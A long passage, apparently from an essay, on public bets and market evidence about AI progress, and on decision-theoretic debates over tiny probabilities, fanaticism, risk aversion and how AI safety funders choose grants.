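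Caplan changed his mind much more visibly. In *AI Bet!*, he reported that ChatGPT had earned a D on his labour economics midterm, and argued that at least 95% of new technologies overpromise and underdeliver. Barnett, who studied AI trends at Epoch AI, bet him $500 in January 2023. Three months later, GPT-4 took the same exam and got an A. "Base rates have clearly failed me," Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, though he gave himself a 10–15% chance of still winning by luck. He then gave GPT-4 an exam from a new course, in case the first had leaked into the training data, and *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it got the highest score in the class. In 2026, however, Caplan still scoffed at the idea of AI-driven extinction.

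Barnett had lost confidence in a bet of his own. In 2022, he and Tamay Besiroglu offered even odds that no more than one of a list of AI milestones would happen by January 2026. The list included scoring above 90% on a test of competition mathematics, according to the page for the market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. Barnett wrote on that page that "my AI timelines were simply too long", and admitted that he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones and that extending past trends would have shown he was likely to lose.

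The bet between Marcus, a prominent sceptic of generative AI, and Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, is much stronger evidence of Brundage's views than of Marcus's. Under the terms in Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if he loses and Brundage gives $20,000 if he does. Brundage needs to be at least 91% confident to expect a profit, whereas Marcus could accept the bet while thinking that AI would probably succeed. Three of the ten tasks are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre discoveries, and AI has to manage at least one of these for Brundage to win, even if it completes the other seven. The bet is unresolved, but the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* at one point gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

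The terms of a public bet can be a poor match for the belief behind it. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025) agreed that Remmelt would receive $25,000 if at least two of three companies' revenues fell below set levels, and pay $5,000 otherwise. Remmelt put his chance of winning at about 25%, which gave the bet an expected value of $2,500 for him. Abramovitch put it at 4%. But Remmelt also thought a crash would most likely come from investors pulling out while customers kept paying, in which case he would lose. He soon cut his estimate to 12.5%, which lowered the expected value to minus $1,250, though he still thought a crash was fairly likely. By early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had already earned too much for him to win, and Abramovitch asked for payment.

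The growth bet is the largest of the five and too recent to have changed anyone's view. Accepting it may imply more confidence in explosive growth than the 20% break-even probability, because money is worth less in a much richer world. If Albanie or Cohen has logarithmic utility and would be twice as rich after explosive growth, each dollar won is worth half as much as a dollar today, and the break-even probability rises to 33%. If MacAskill wins, Moll will send the $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or existential risk.

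### Interest rates as a wager

Investors bet much larger sums on the future every day. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that their behaviour is evidence against imminent transformative AI, defined as AI that either raises global growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. People who expect to be far richer or dead in 20 years have little reason to save. They would save less and borrow more, which would push up long-term real interest rates. Share prices are harder to interpret, because safe AI might raise them and dangerous AI might lower them. Even the effect of rapid growth on share prices is unclear, since higher interest rates reduce the present value of companies' future profits.

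The paper finds that in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds have tended to precede faster growth. The periods studied overlap and none includes growth near 30%, so the pattern supports the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it would be. In the blog post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. An essay version shared first prize in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest.

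Rates have since risen. The real yield on 30-year US government bonds reached 3.05% in July 2026, the highest since the Treasury reintroduced these bonds in 2010, according to Real Investment Advice (2026). The arithmetic of Caplan's bet gives a rough idea of how much of this AI could explain. Suppose lenders see a probability p that a dollar repaid in 30 years will be worth almost nothing, because everyone is either dead or fabulously rich. They will then want a rate r for which

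(1 + r)^30 × (1 − p) = (1 + r₀)^30

where r₀ is the rate they would accept if AI weren't a factor. With r at 3.05%, p is about 45% if r₀ is 1%, 26% if it is 2%, and 1% if it is 3%. Nobody knows r₀ well enough to choose between these. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) links the big recent jumps in real yields to tariffs and the war with Iran.

Studies of individual AI announcements avoid some of this confusion, and their results point the other way. Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* found that long-term yields typically fell around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model, this means investors came to expect less growth. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* found that yields fell by 0.09 percentage points over fifteen days around 17 AI events, but attributed the fall to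 investors expecting AI to improve the government's finances. The same fall in yields can therefore suggest disappointment or optimism about AI, depending on the model.

The theory also has gaps. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth "is not really one thing." If AI brings new goods, such as drugs that add decades of healthy life, people may want to save more to afford them. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) strengthens the original argument. In its model, each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, and competition for that share could lift interest rates to 10–16% beforehand. Actual rates are far below that. The low rates of 2023 were good evidence that investors weren't expecting an economic transformation, and none has happened yet. They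 were weaker evidence about AI's abilities, which most forecasters also underestimated.

### Cowen's challenge to short the market

Cowen has asked people who fear AI why they don't short the market, which means betting that share prices will fall. Many answer that nobody can profit from the apocalypse. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he replied that they could profit from signs of trouble beforehand. He argued that if they expect no warning signs in the markets, they are predicting that no future evidence will persuade any more investors, which suggests their argument is weak.

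That last step is doubtful. An investor who thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone can still hold AI shares, because the shares may do very well in the other 80% of cases, the only ones in which the investor can use the money. Share prices might therefore keep rising even as more investors come to fear extinction. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reprints an essay titled "The end times portfolio is long", which describes others who argue that people worried about AI should buy AI shares. Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him bullish investment advice, such as buying Nvidia. He writes that, for an investor, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble.

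Cowen restated the challenge in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026), after the journalist Tom Chivers made a similar point. This time he suggested keeping a normal portfolio and spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay out only if the market falls a long way. This answers the complaint that shorting would lose money in a boom. Cowen thinks most bad scenarios include a frightening period in which the options would pay out, and that people who won't buy them don't expect things to go so badly.

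Whether the options are worth buying depends on how soon the pessimist expects trouble. Suppose $10,000 of options would pay $200,000 in a crash. Someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 20% over 20 years, and thinks half of catastrophes would crash the market first, gets an extra 0.5% chance of a payout each year. That extra chance is worth $1,000, so the options are worth their price only if the chance of an ordinary crash is worth at least the other $9,000. If the same 20% risk falls within four years, the extra chance is about 2.5% a year and worth $5,000. Cowen's challenge is fair for people who expect disaster very soon and expect it to be visible in advance. Other people can sincerely fear extinction and still decline to buy the options.

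Investors who have made money from AI's rise haven't tested that fear either. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who predicted very rapid progress, runs a fund based on his forecasts. Its gains and losses can show whether he was right about chips, electricity and company profits, but not whether advanced AI will be safe. *The AI Skepticism Map* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that Aschenbrenner and the investor Michael Burry have also placed large bets against some AI shares. These bets may reflect a view about which companies are overpriced, and they aren't evidence about extinction risk.

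### Small stakes and willing opponents

Most of the personal bets are too small to deter bluffing. Someone with a true p(doom) of 10% who took Yudkowsky's side in 2017 would have had an expected loss of about $22 ($100 − 0.9 × $136), which is small compared with the value of years of publicity. Marcus and Brundage reduced the penalty for bluffing further by pledging to donate the same amounts whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

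People also choose which bets to take. Caplan complained in a 2013 post quoted by Econlib (2013) that getting people who are wrong to bet is "like pulling teeth." Those who accept tend to be unusually confident or to enjoy betting, so their odds are weak evidence of what most researchers believe. A winning record can also mislead. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that, on Caplan's own figures, someone who always bets against new technologies will be right at least 95% of the time but will miss every technology that matters.

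A refusal is even harder to interpret. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk over his AI predictions in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. An investor later raised a similar offer to $10 million, according to Marcus's *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Even $10 million is a small incentive for someone as rich as Musk, and he loses nothing by ignoring a challenge.

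Settling a bet can require considerable judgement. Christiano and Yudkowsky had at different times mentioned AI built before the 2025 olympiad and AI built by the end of 2025, so Christiano had to explain which version he meant on the page for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about their bet. Caplan grades the AI in his bet with Barnett, although Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a $5,000 bet about whether AI will transform the world economy by 2044, part of which Caplan also judges. Marcus and Brundage have amended their terms since publishing them, and a panel will decide what counts as a Nobel-calibre discovery.

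These arrangements depend on reputation, since the growth bet has no escrow and Ho could owe $200,000 on his word alone. But reputation also gives people reasons to bet that are unrelated to expected profit. Colbourn wanted his €10,000 bet to be large enough to show how serious he was. After agreeing to his bet with Brundage, Marcus added a note telling readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

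## Tiny probabilities, huge stakes and the charge of fanaticism

The largest bet that Sam Bankman-Fried said he would take was hypothetical. In January 2022, he told Tyler Cowen he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be risk neutral about social welfare (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, 2022). Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance of losing everything, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it and keep playing, double or nothing.

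Bankman-Fried accepted with one caveat, that the two Earths had to be in universes that couldn't interact. Otherwise people from the first Earth might eventually have settled the second, and a copy would add less than it seemed to. Cowen asked whether a player who kept going would "St. Petersburg paradox" himself into nonexistence. Bankman-Fried answered that this wouldn't necessarily happen: "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

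As with money staked on the 51% coin, each round raises the expected number of Earths but cuts the chance that any are left by almost half. Bankman-Fried's answer is therefore correct for any fixed number of rounds, but Cowen had asked about someone who keeps playing. Because one more round always raises the expected value, no stopping point is best. A player who always prefers one more round never stops and is certain to lose everything.

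Mathematicians have argued about the St Petersburg paradox since the eighteenth century. In it, a casino flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. The chance of needing exactly n flips is 1/2^n and the prize is $2^n, so each possible length adds $1 to the expected value. The game has no maximum length, so its expected value is infinite. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* points out that someone who maximises expected value should pay any finite price to play, although they will probably win $4 or less.

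The paradox has easy answers when the prizes are money. A casino with $1 trillion can't pay the largest prizes, which cuts the game's expected value to about $41. A player whose utility is the logarithm of the prize would swap the game for a guaranteed $4. Neither answer helps if the prizes are amounts of good done and there is no limit to how much good is possible.

One defence of Bankman-Fried's answer is that people refuse the bet because they misunderstand what they could win. The world's value includes everyone's future as well as the present, so doubling the population wouldn't double it. A prize that did might be a world where nobody ages or suffers and everyone is much wiser, and some people would consider risking a great deal for that. Declining the bet also carries some risk, because the world is already in some danger.

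This is a reasonable warning about the first flip. For later flips, however, the same defence relies on the claim that after enough doublings the universe would be nearly perfect and nothing more would be worth the risk. If so, value has an upper limit, and Cowen's game, in which value doubles every time, can't go on. One sympathetic reader raised a different doubt, saying he wasn't confident enough in expected value maximisation itself to stake the universe on it.

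### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Refusing such gambles also has drawbacks, as Beckstead and Thomas showed in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023). Suppose you are about to die and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working. You accept, and he offers 100 years at 99.8%, then 1,000 years at 99.7%. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and makes the ticket 0.1% less likely to work. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

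Every trade looked excellent, but the whole series was a disaster. The general argument starts with any certain good. Suppose that a large enough increase in a prize can always make up for a slight fall in its probability. Then some slightly riskier option is better than the certain good, another is better than that one, and so on. A finite number of steps takes the probability below any level you choose. If "better than" is transitive, so that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, the last option must be better than the certain good. Anyone who ranks gambles therefore has to accept at least one of these:

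- Recklessness: for any certain good, and any chance of success above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better.
- Timidity: in some cases, no increase in a prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- Intransitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave intransitivity aside, which leaves timidity and recklessness. People who maximise expected value are timid if value has an upper limit and reckless if it doesn't.

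To see timidity at work, suppose that the value of a ticket's prize is

years / (years + 1,000)

which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. A person with this scale accepts the devil's first six trades and holds a ticket for a million years that works with a probability of 99.4%. A million years is worth 0.999001 on the scale. The seventh trade would multiply the chance of success by 0.999, and no prize can be worth more than 1, so the person refuses it whatever the devil offers.

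That seems sensible, but the same kind of limit has strange implications in other cases. If the value of the whole world has a ceiling, the importance of helping people now depends on how close the world already is to it. Greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of poor people might then be trivial because things went wonderfully in remote galaxies long ago. Timid people also take some strange long shots. Historians in a utopia might be unable to quite rule out that its happy past is a fabrication. A policy that helps a few people only if the past was secretly terrible could then be better than one that helps everyone if the past was good, because additional good counts for so little when the world is near the ceiling.

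Recklessness leads to a different problem. Take two separate St Petersburg gambles whose prizes are units of good. The second will have a finite result, whatever it is, and you would swap that result for a try at the first. Yet the two gambles are identical, so the first can't be better. Beckstead and Thomas prove that a similar conflict arises for every reckless theory, even one that doesn't use expected value. A reckless person who thinks infinite goods are possible will also prefer the slightest chance of one to any finite good. Bankman-Fried told Cowen that he no longer knew what the right framework was once infinity was involved.

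### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Many philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean recklessness, the view that any chance, however tiny, of a large enough good is better than any modest good that is certain. Wilkinson (*In defense of fanaticism*, 2020) accepts this view. He imagines a donor with $2,000 who could either buy malaria nets that are certain to save one life or fund research with a minuscule chance of letting infinitely many happy minds exist in the far future. His own intuition is to buy the nets, but he thinks intuitions about tiny probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million.

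His main argument is that rejecting fanaticism leads to something worse. Suppose you think a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize is never better than saving 1,000 lives for certain, however large the prize, but is better than saving one life for certain if the prize is large enough. Multiplying both outcomes in the second choice by 1,000 means the certain option saves 1,000 lives, so you no longer prefer the gamble, even though the two choices have the same structure.

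You could avoid the switch by holding that a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize, however large, is never better than a certain good, however small. This implies that somewhere between one in a billion and certainty, there are two almost identical probabilities where an astronomical prize at the lower one is no better than a trivial prize at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both this result and the switch more absurd than fanaticism.

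He also argues that people who reject fanaticism may have to study ancient Egypt before choosing a charity, because their ranking of two gambles can depend on how much good there has already been in the world, even though neither gamble affects that amount. *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2023) defends this argument against later objections.

These arguments make fanaticism harder to dismiss as a mistake in reasoning. But Wilkinson assumes that the value of lives adds up without limit, and someone who finds the switch at 1,000 lives tolerable need not accept fanaticism. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), replying to Beckstead and Thomas that decision theory is a tool that fails when values are huge, and that people can set it aside when it gives bad results. That is a fair answer to a puzzle about the devil, but a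 funder who sets decision theory aside still has to decide which grants to make, and needs some idea of where the theory stops working.

### Rounding tiny chances down to zero

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, the philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people should treat probabilities below some very small threshold as zero, whatever is at stake, and maximise expected utility over the rest. Someone who ignores chances below 1 in 10^30 would pay at most $99 for the St Petersburg game. The rule also protects against Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring you a fortune tomorrow. You can refuse, however large the fortune, if the chance that the stranger will deliver it is below your threshold.

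Ignoring tiny probabilities causes problems when many of them add up. Suppose an asteroid will destroy the Earth unless someone deflects it, and a billion people could each fire a missile with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding. If everyone fires, the chance that at least one missile works is about 63%. But if they all ignore chances below 1 in 100 million, each person sees a downside to firing and no benefit, so nobody fires.

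A more refined version, called tail discounting, ignores the very best and very worst outcomes of each gamble when their combined probability is small. It has a different weakness. People who follow it can end up paying for something they could have kept for free, as the philosopher Petra Kosonen explains in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*.

Rethink Priorities defends a narrower rule: people may sometimes round a tiny chance down to zero when their evidence is too coarse to support any particular number. This covers the chance that a mugger is telling the truth, which is a vague impression, because no evidence could settle whether it is one in a billion or one in a trillion. The chance of 100 tails in a row is also tiny, but anyone can calculate it, and the missiles' chances are known too, so the rule doesn't allow people to ignore either.

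This version is the most useful for grantmakers, but it makes the dispute about how good their evidence is. They usually estimate the effect of an AI safety grant by multiplying several guesses, which makes the estimate look more like the mugger's promise than the missile's success rate. The comparison is incomplete because the individual guesses are often of ordinary size, such as a 5% chance that a research project works. A funder can check whether the evidence supports each guess, even if the product is too small to judge directly.

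### Does AI safety depend on fanaticism?

The total risk from AI is poorly described as a Pascal's mugging, in which enormous stakes excuse a negligible probability, though critics sometimes describe AI safety this way. Even the typical superforecaster in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 1 in 260, and the typical expert put it much higher. These estimates may be wrong, but nobody needs an unusual theory of value to take seriously a 1 in 260 chance that everyone dies. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that the case for prioritising the far future survives even if people ignore tiny probabilities.

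The effect of one grant is much smaller. Cost estimates suggested on the Effective Altruism Forum imply that $10 million reduces existential risk by between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. People act on smaller chances every day. An American has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a car crash each year. Spread over 1,000 trips, that is 1 in 10 million per trip, and a seat belt removes only part of it. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, gives seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors as examples. It is hard to find a rule that excludes mainstream projects for protecting the long-run future without also excluding these. But he also thinks it would be naive to say that preventing extinction should come first even if the chance of success were one in a quadrillion.

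A choice is fanatical only if it combines a small probability with a prize so large that it would outweigh almost any sacrifice. A $10 million grant that cuts extinction risk by one in a million isn't fanatical, because it is already good value for the people alive today. By contrast, the philosopher Nick Bostrom claimed in 2013 that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point could be worth at least 100 times as much as saving a million lives. Such a cut saves only about 80 people alive today in expectation, so the claim depends on counting around 10^16 future lives. With that many lives at stake, the cut would still be worth more than saving a million people if it were 50 times smaller.

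AI safety funders can therefore avoid fanaticism, but only if they are willing to stop funding projects whose effects are too small to justify the cost without counting astronomical numbers of future people. The seat belt comparison is also limited, because crash statistics show that seat belts save lives, while an AI safety grant might do nothing or make things worse.

### Duffy's twelve scenarios

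In 2023 Laura Duffy, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, tested how much good spending on existential risk does if the far future is ignored. Her model gave equal value to everyone who lives in the next 120 to 180 years and none to anyone later. She compared malaria nets with twelve hypothetical projects that cost $100 million each. The projects differed in their chance of having any effect, the chance that an effect would be good, and how much a good effect would reduce the risk or a bad one increase it.

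For a project with a 90% chance of having an effect and a 90% chance that the effect is good, suppose that success removes 9 basis points per $1 billion and backfiring adds 3. The expected reduction is

0.9 × (0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 3) = 7.0 basis points per $1 billion

which is close to Duffy's scenario 7. The table shows six of the twelve. She measured benefits in years of healthy life per $1,000, and malaria nets provided about 19.

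| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Chance an effect is good | Basis points removed per $1 billion, on average | Healthy years per $1,000 | Compared with nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.2 | 13 | 0.7 times |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.8 | 88 | 5 times |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 1.6 | 188 | 10 times |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 7.2 | 844 | 44 times |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 6.9 | 806 | 42 times |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 567 | 67,125 | 3,500 times |

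For a risk-neutral donor, a project has to remove about 1.5 basis points of risk per $1 billion to be ten times as good as malaria nets. That is roughly $670 million per basis point, towards the expensive end of the range suggested on the forum. Duffy considered scenarios 10 to 12 implausible because they involved larger reductions than even optimistic researchers usually expect. The remaining nine ranged from slightly worse than nets to more than 40 times better.

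So the case for reducing existential risk doesn't have to rest on trillions of future people, but it relies on untested estimates. Duffy noted that some of her assumptions favoured existential risk projects. She assumed that every project did more good than harm on average, and that a backfiring project raised risk by less than a success would have lowered it. The result also depends on what existential risk projects are compared with. With Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much hens can suffer or enjoy life, campaigns against battery cages provided the equivalent of 1,132 healthy years per $1,000, more than existential risk projects did in any of the nine plausible scenarios.

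Her results changed much more when she dropped risk neutrality, and the direction depended on what the donor wanted to avoid. Some donors dislike the risk that their own money will achieve nothing or do harm. Even slight aversion of this kind made a project worse than doing nothing if any effect it had was 45% likely to be harmful. This was true of scenario 9, which had been 42 times as good as nets. Projects for which any effect was 90% likely to be good stayed better than doing nothing under slight or moderate aversion, but most of the plausible ones were no longer ten times as good as nets.

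Other donors value lowering the probability of a catastrophe, whether or not one would have happened, but worry that their estimates of the effect are wrong. At the lower level of aversion to this uncertainty, scenarios 4 and 7 were still more than ten times as good as nets, while scenarios 1 and 9 lost value. At the higher level, scenarios like 1 and 9 usually became harmful.

In a companion model that Duffy built, a risky project whose benefits last for 10,000 to 100,000 years ranked first for a risk-neutral donor, with a score of about 100,000 units per $1,000. It ranked last, at about minus 200,000, for a donor moderately averse to making no difference. Malaria nets scored close to 20 for the first donor and about 16 for the second.

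Aversion to making no difference is understandable, but it can be self-defeating when many donors share it. Everyone in the asteroid example could refuse to fire because their own missile will almost certainly miss, and then nothing would stop the asteroid. A donor who cares mainly about what happens to the world should ask how a project changes everyone's chances, and accept that their own contribution will probably make no difference.

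The remaining kind of caution in Duffy's model is about the state of the world. Duffy used a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak to model a donor who especially wants to avoid the worst outcomes. Such a donor has more reason to prevent extinction relative to other causes, although nets were still within a factor of ten of several plausible projects.

### Buchak's theory of risk

Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility lets people be cautious about good done without claiming that each further life saved is worth less. For a gamble with two outcomes, start with the value of the worse one and add part of the difference:

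worse + r(p) × (better − worse)

Here p is the probability of the better outcome and r is the person's risk function, which turns probabilities into weights. It must rise with p, from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p^1.5, the better outcome gets less weight than its probability, so the person is risk averse.

Suppose a person can either save 100 lives for certain or take an even chance of saving 220 or none. Since r(0.5) is about 0.35, the gamble is worth 0 + 0.35 × 220, or about 78 lives, and the person chooses the certain 100. The gamble would be worth taking only if it offered at least 283 lives. Every life counts equally, and the caution comes entirely from the weight on the better outcome.

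Buchak's theory doesn't prevent fanaticism. With the same risk function, a one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of one in a billion, so the prize has to be a billion times as large as a guaranteed good instead of a million times. If value has no limit, some prize is still large enough.

### When risk aversion favours extinction

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew used Buchak's theory to reach a much more disturbing result. He imagined a donor choosing between a fund that makes human extinction slightly less likely and one that makes it slightly more likely. In his example, the future could be long and happy, long and miserable, mediocre, or cut short by extinction within a century. He used rough numbers and measured value in years of extremely happy life.

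| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mediocre | 10^11 | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

Each fund changes the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other probabilities rise or fall in proportion. A risk-neutral donor should donate to prevent extinction, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. That donation adds about a billion happy years in expectation.

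Now suppose that the donor's risk function is p^1.5. The happy future is the best outcome, so its weight is (1/100,000)^1.5, or about 1 in 32 million. The miserable future is the worst, so its weight is what remains after weighting everything better:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1.5

which is about 1 in 6.7 million. The miserable future now counts almost five times as much as the happy one, although it is 100 times less likely. Since preventing extinction makes both more likely, the risk-averse donor should prefer the fund that hastens it. This donor isn't extraordinarily cautious, and would choose a certain 36 lives over an even chance of 100 but not a certain 35.

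Pettigrew hoped to make people think harder about how attitudes to risk should affect moral decisions, and did not want anyone to act on his result. The result also depends on the chance of the long miserable future, which nobody knows. It assumes a chance of 1 in 10 million. If the chance were below about 1 in 24 million, then by the same formula a donor with this risk function should go back to preventing extinction. For a more risk-averse donor, it would have to be lower still. Pettigrew agreed, when a critic asked, that the result was reasonably sensitive to this probability.

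It also depends on what else the donation does. If the fund that prevents extinction also makes a good future more likely than a bad one, it soon becomes the better choice for the p^1.5 donor, though more cautious people might still disagree. This matters for AI safety because much of the work is meant to stop AI systems, or the people who control them, from producing a terrible future as well as from killing everyone.

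Duffy and Pettigrew used the same theory of risk but got opposite results because their models had different worst outcomes. Duffy's model included the loss of humanity's future among the worst states, so risk aversion favoured preventing extinction. Pettigrew added a future worse than extinction, so risk aversion favoured avoiding that future instead. Advice to AI safety funders to be more risk averse is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which outcome they should most want to avoid.

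One critic argued that if Buchak's theory is meant to describe reasonable caution, this conclusion is evidence that it fails. Most people would think it insane to destroy the world to avoid a 1 in 10 million risk of a terrible future when a wonderful one was much more likely. Pettigrew replied that expected utility theory also has strange implications about the far future. For example, it implies that a 1 in 10^14 increase in the chance of a billion-year future is better than saving a million lives now. The reply is fair, but it weakens the case for using either theory to make such decisions.

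### Choosing for people who are more cautious

Pettigrew also argued that the problem might affect donors who aren't risk averse themselves. He imagined eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. They agree about the odds and about how much reaching the top is worth, but five would go on and three would turn back. The leader has no time to consult them and knows that her fall would injure everyone. Pettigrew thought she should turn back.

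Buchak proposed that someone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if it is known, and otherwise the most cautious reasonable attitude. Pettigrew thought this too strict, because it would forbid a risk if there were even a one-in-a-million chance that the person would object. In his version, people whose choices could harm others should combine the risk attitudes of everyone affected and give extra weight to the more cautious ones. Experiments suggest that most people are risk averse, so even a risk-neutral donor might have to choose as a cautious one would.

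A utilitarian can reject this principle outright. On that view, someone deciding whether to divert a runaway trolley to save five people doesn't have to adopt the moral views of a friend who disagrees, and has no more reason to adopt the friend's attitude to risk. Pettigrew answered that attitudes to risk are more like preferences than beliefs about what is right. If so, respecting them is closer to respecting what people want for their own lives, which many non-utilitarians consider important.

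The philosopher Andreas Mogensen objected that the principle doesn't extend well to future generations. The same eight climbers exist whatever their leader decides, so it is fairly clear how to respect their attitudes to risk. But decisions about extinction change who will ever exist. He argued that no known way of combining people's interests both respects their attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and gives acceptable results when it can change. This doesn't help a donor who is personally risk averse and accepts Buchak's theory, but it undermines the claim that everyone else has to defer to the caution of people who may never be born.

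## Gambles with more than money: AI companies, pauses and long shots

A donor whose grant fails usually loses little beyond the money, so funders often count a failed grant as having zero value. People who start AI companies or plan last-ditch attempts to prevent disaster can't assume their failures will be as harmless. A failed strategy may have sped up a race, discredited a cause or closed off a better option, which affects everyone.

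Suppose a funder can do 2 units of good for certain, or back a long shot with a 10% chance of doing 30. If failure costs nothing further, the long shot is worth 0.1 × 30 = 3 units, and swinging for the fences is the better choice. Now suppose that one in nine of the failures does 20 units of harm. The long shot is then worth

0.1 × 30 + 0.8 × 0 − 0.1 × 20 = 1 unit

and the certain option wins, although success is just as likely and just as valuable as before. Any harm above 10 units, a third of what success would achieve, is enough to reverse the choice. A funder who accepts a 90% chance of failure therefore also needs to ask how many of the failures would do damage, and how much.

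### When any one person can act

Some risky acts need only one willing person. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of well-meaning people who could each take an action that affects everyone. If each relies on their own judgement, the action happens more often than it should. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, starts from the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

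Suppose five people could each take an action whose true value is −1. Each estimates its value with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Each has a 16% chance of wrongly acting. The chance that at least one person does so is 58% with five people and 97% with twenty. This happens even though none of them is careless or selfish, because the most optimistic person's estimate determines whether anyone acts.

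Bostrom and colleagues suggest a principle of conformity, under which people give weight to what others in their position think. One version is to act only if most of the group agrees. The table compares the two rules for a group of five. In the last two rows, everyone's estimate also has the same bias of 1.5, either towards acting or against it.

| True value of the act | Errors | Chance it happens if anyone can act | Chance if three of five must agree |
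|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Independent | 58% | 3% |
| +1 | Independent | Over 99% | 97% |
| +1 | Everyone is biased against it | 84% | 17% |
| −1 | Everyone is biased towards it | Over 99% | 83% |

Voting prevents nearly all the harmful acts and blocks few good ones when errors are independent, but it works badly when people share a prejudice. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, points to the paper's concession that history doesn't clearly support its principle. Many valuable acts looked wrong to most people at the time, as in the third row. The fourth row is more worrying for AI, because people at competing AI companies have similar backgrounds and financial reasons for optimism, so asking one another for permission might not stop them.

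Founding an AI company fits the model only roughly, since founders also want money and credit, but the pattern is recognisable. OpenAI's founders worried about Google's control of DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety. Each group may have been right about the company it distrusted. But if every team that believes it would be more careful than the rest starts a laboratory, there will be more laboratories than an impartial judge would choose.

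### Hits-based giving and the OpenAI grant

In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail, if success would be valuable enough. His examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution. The essay also said that a hits-based funder shouldn't insist on strong evidence, expert agreement or an extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest. At a research event the next year, Karnofsky called hits-based giving a consistent theme of Open Philanthropy's work (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

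In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit lab, $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy said the case for the grant depended mainly on the accompanying partnership, under which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work, and Open Philanthropy would learn more about the field. It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic.

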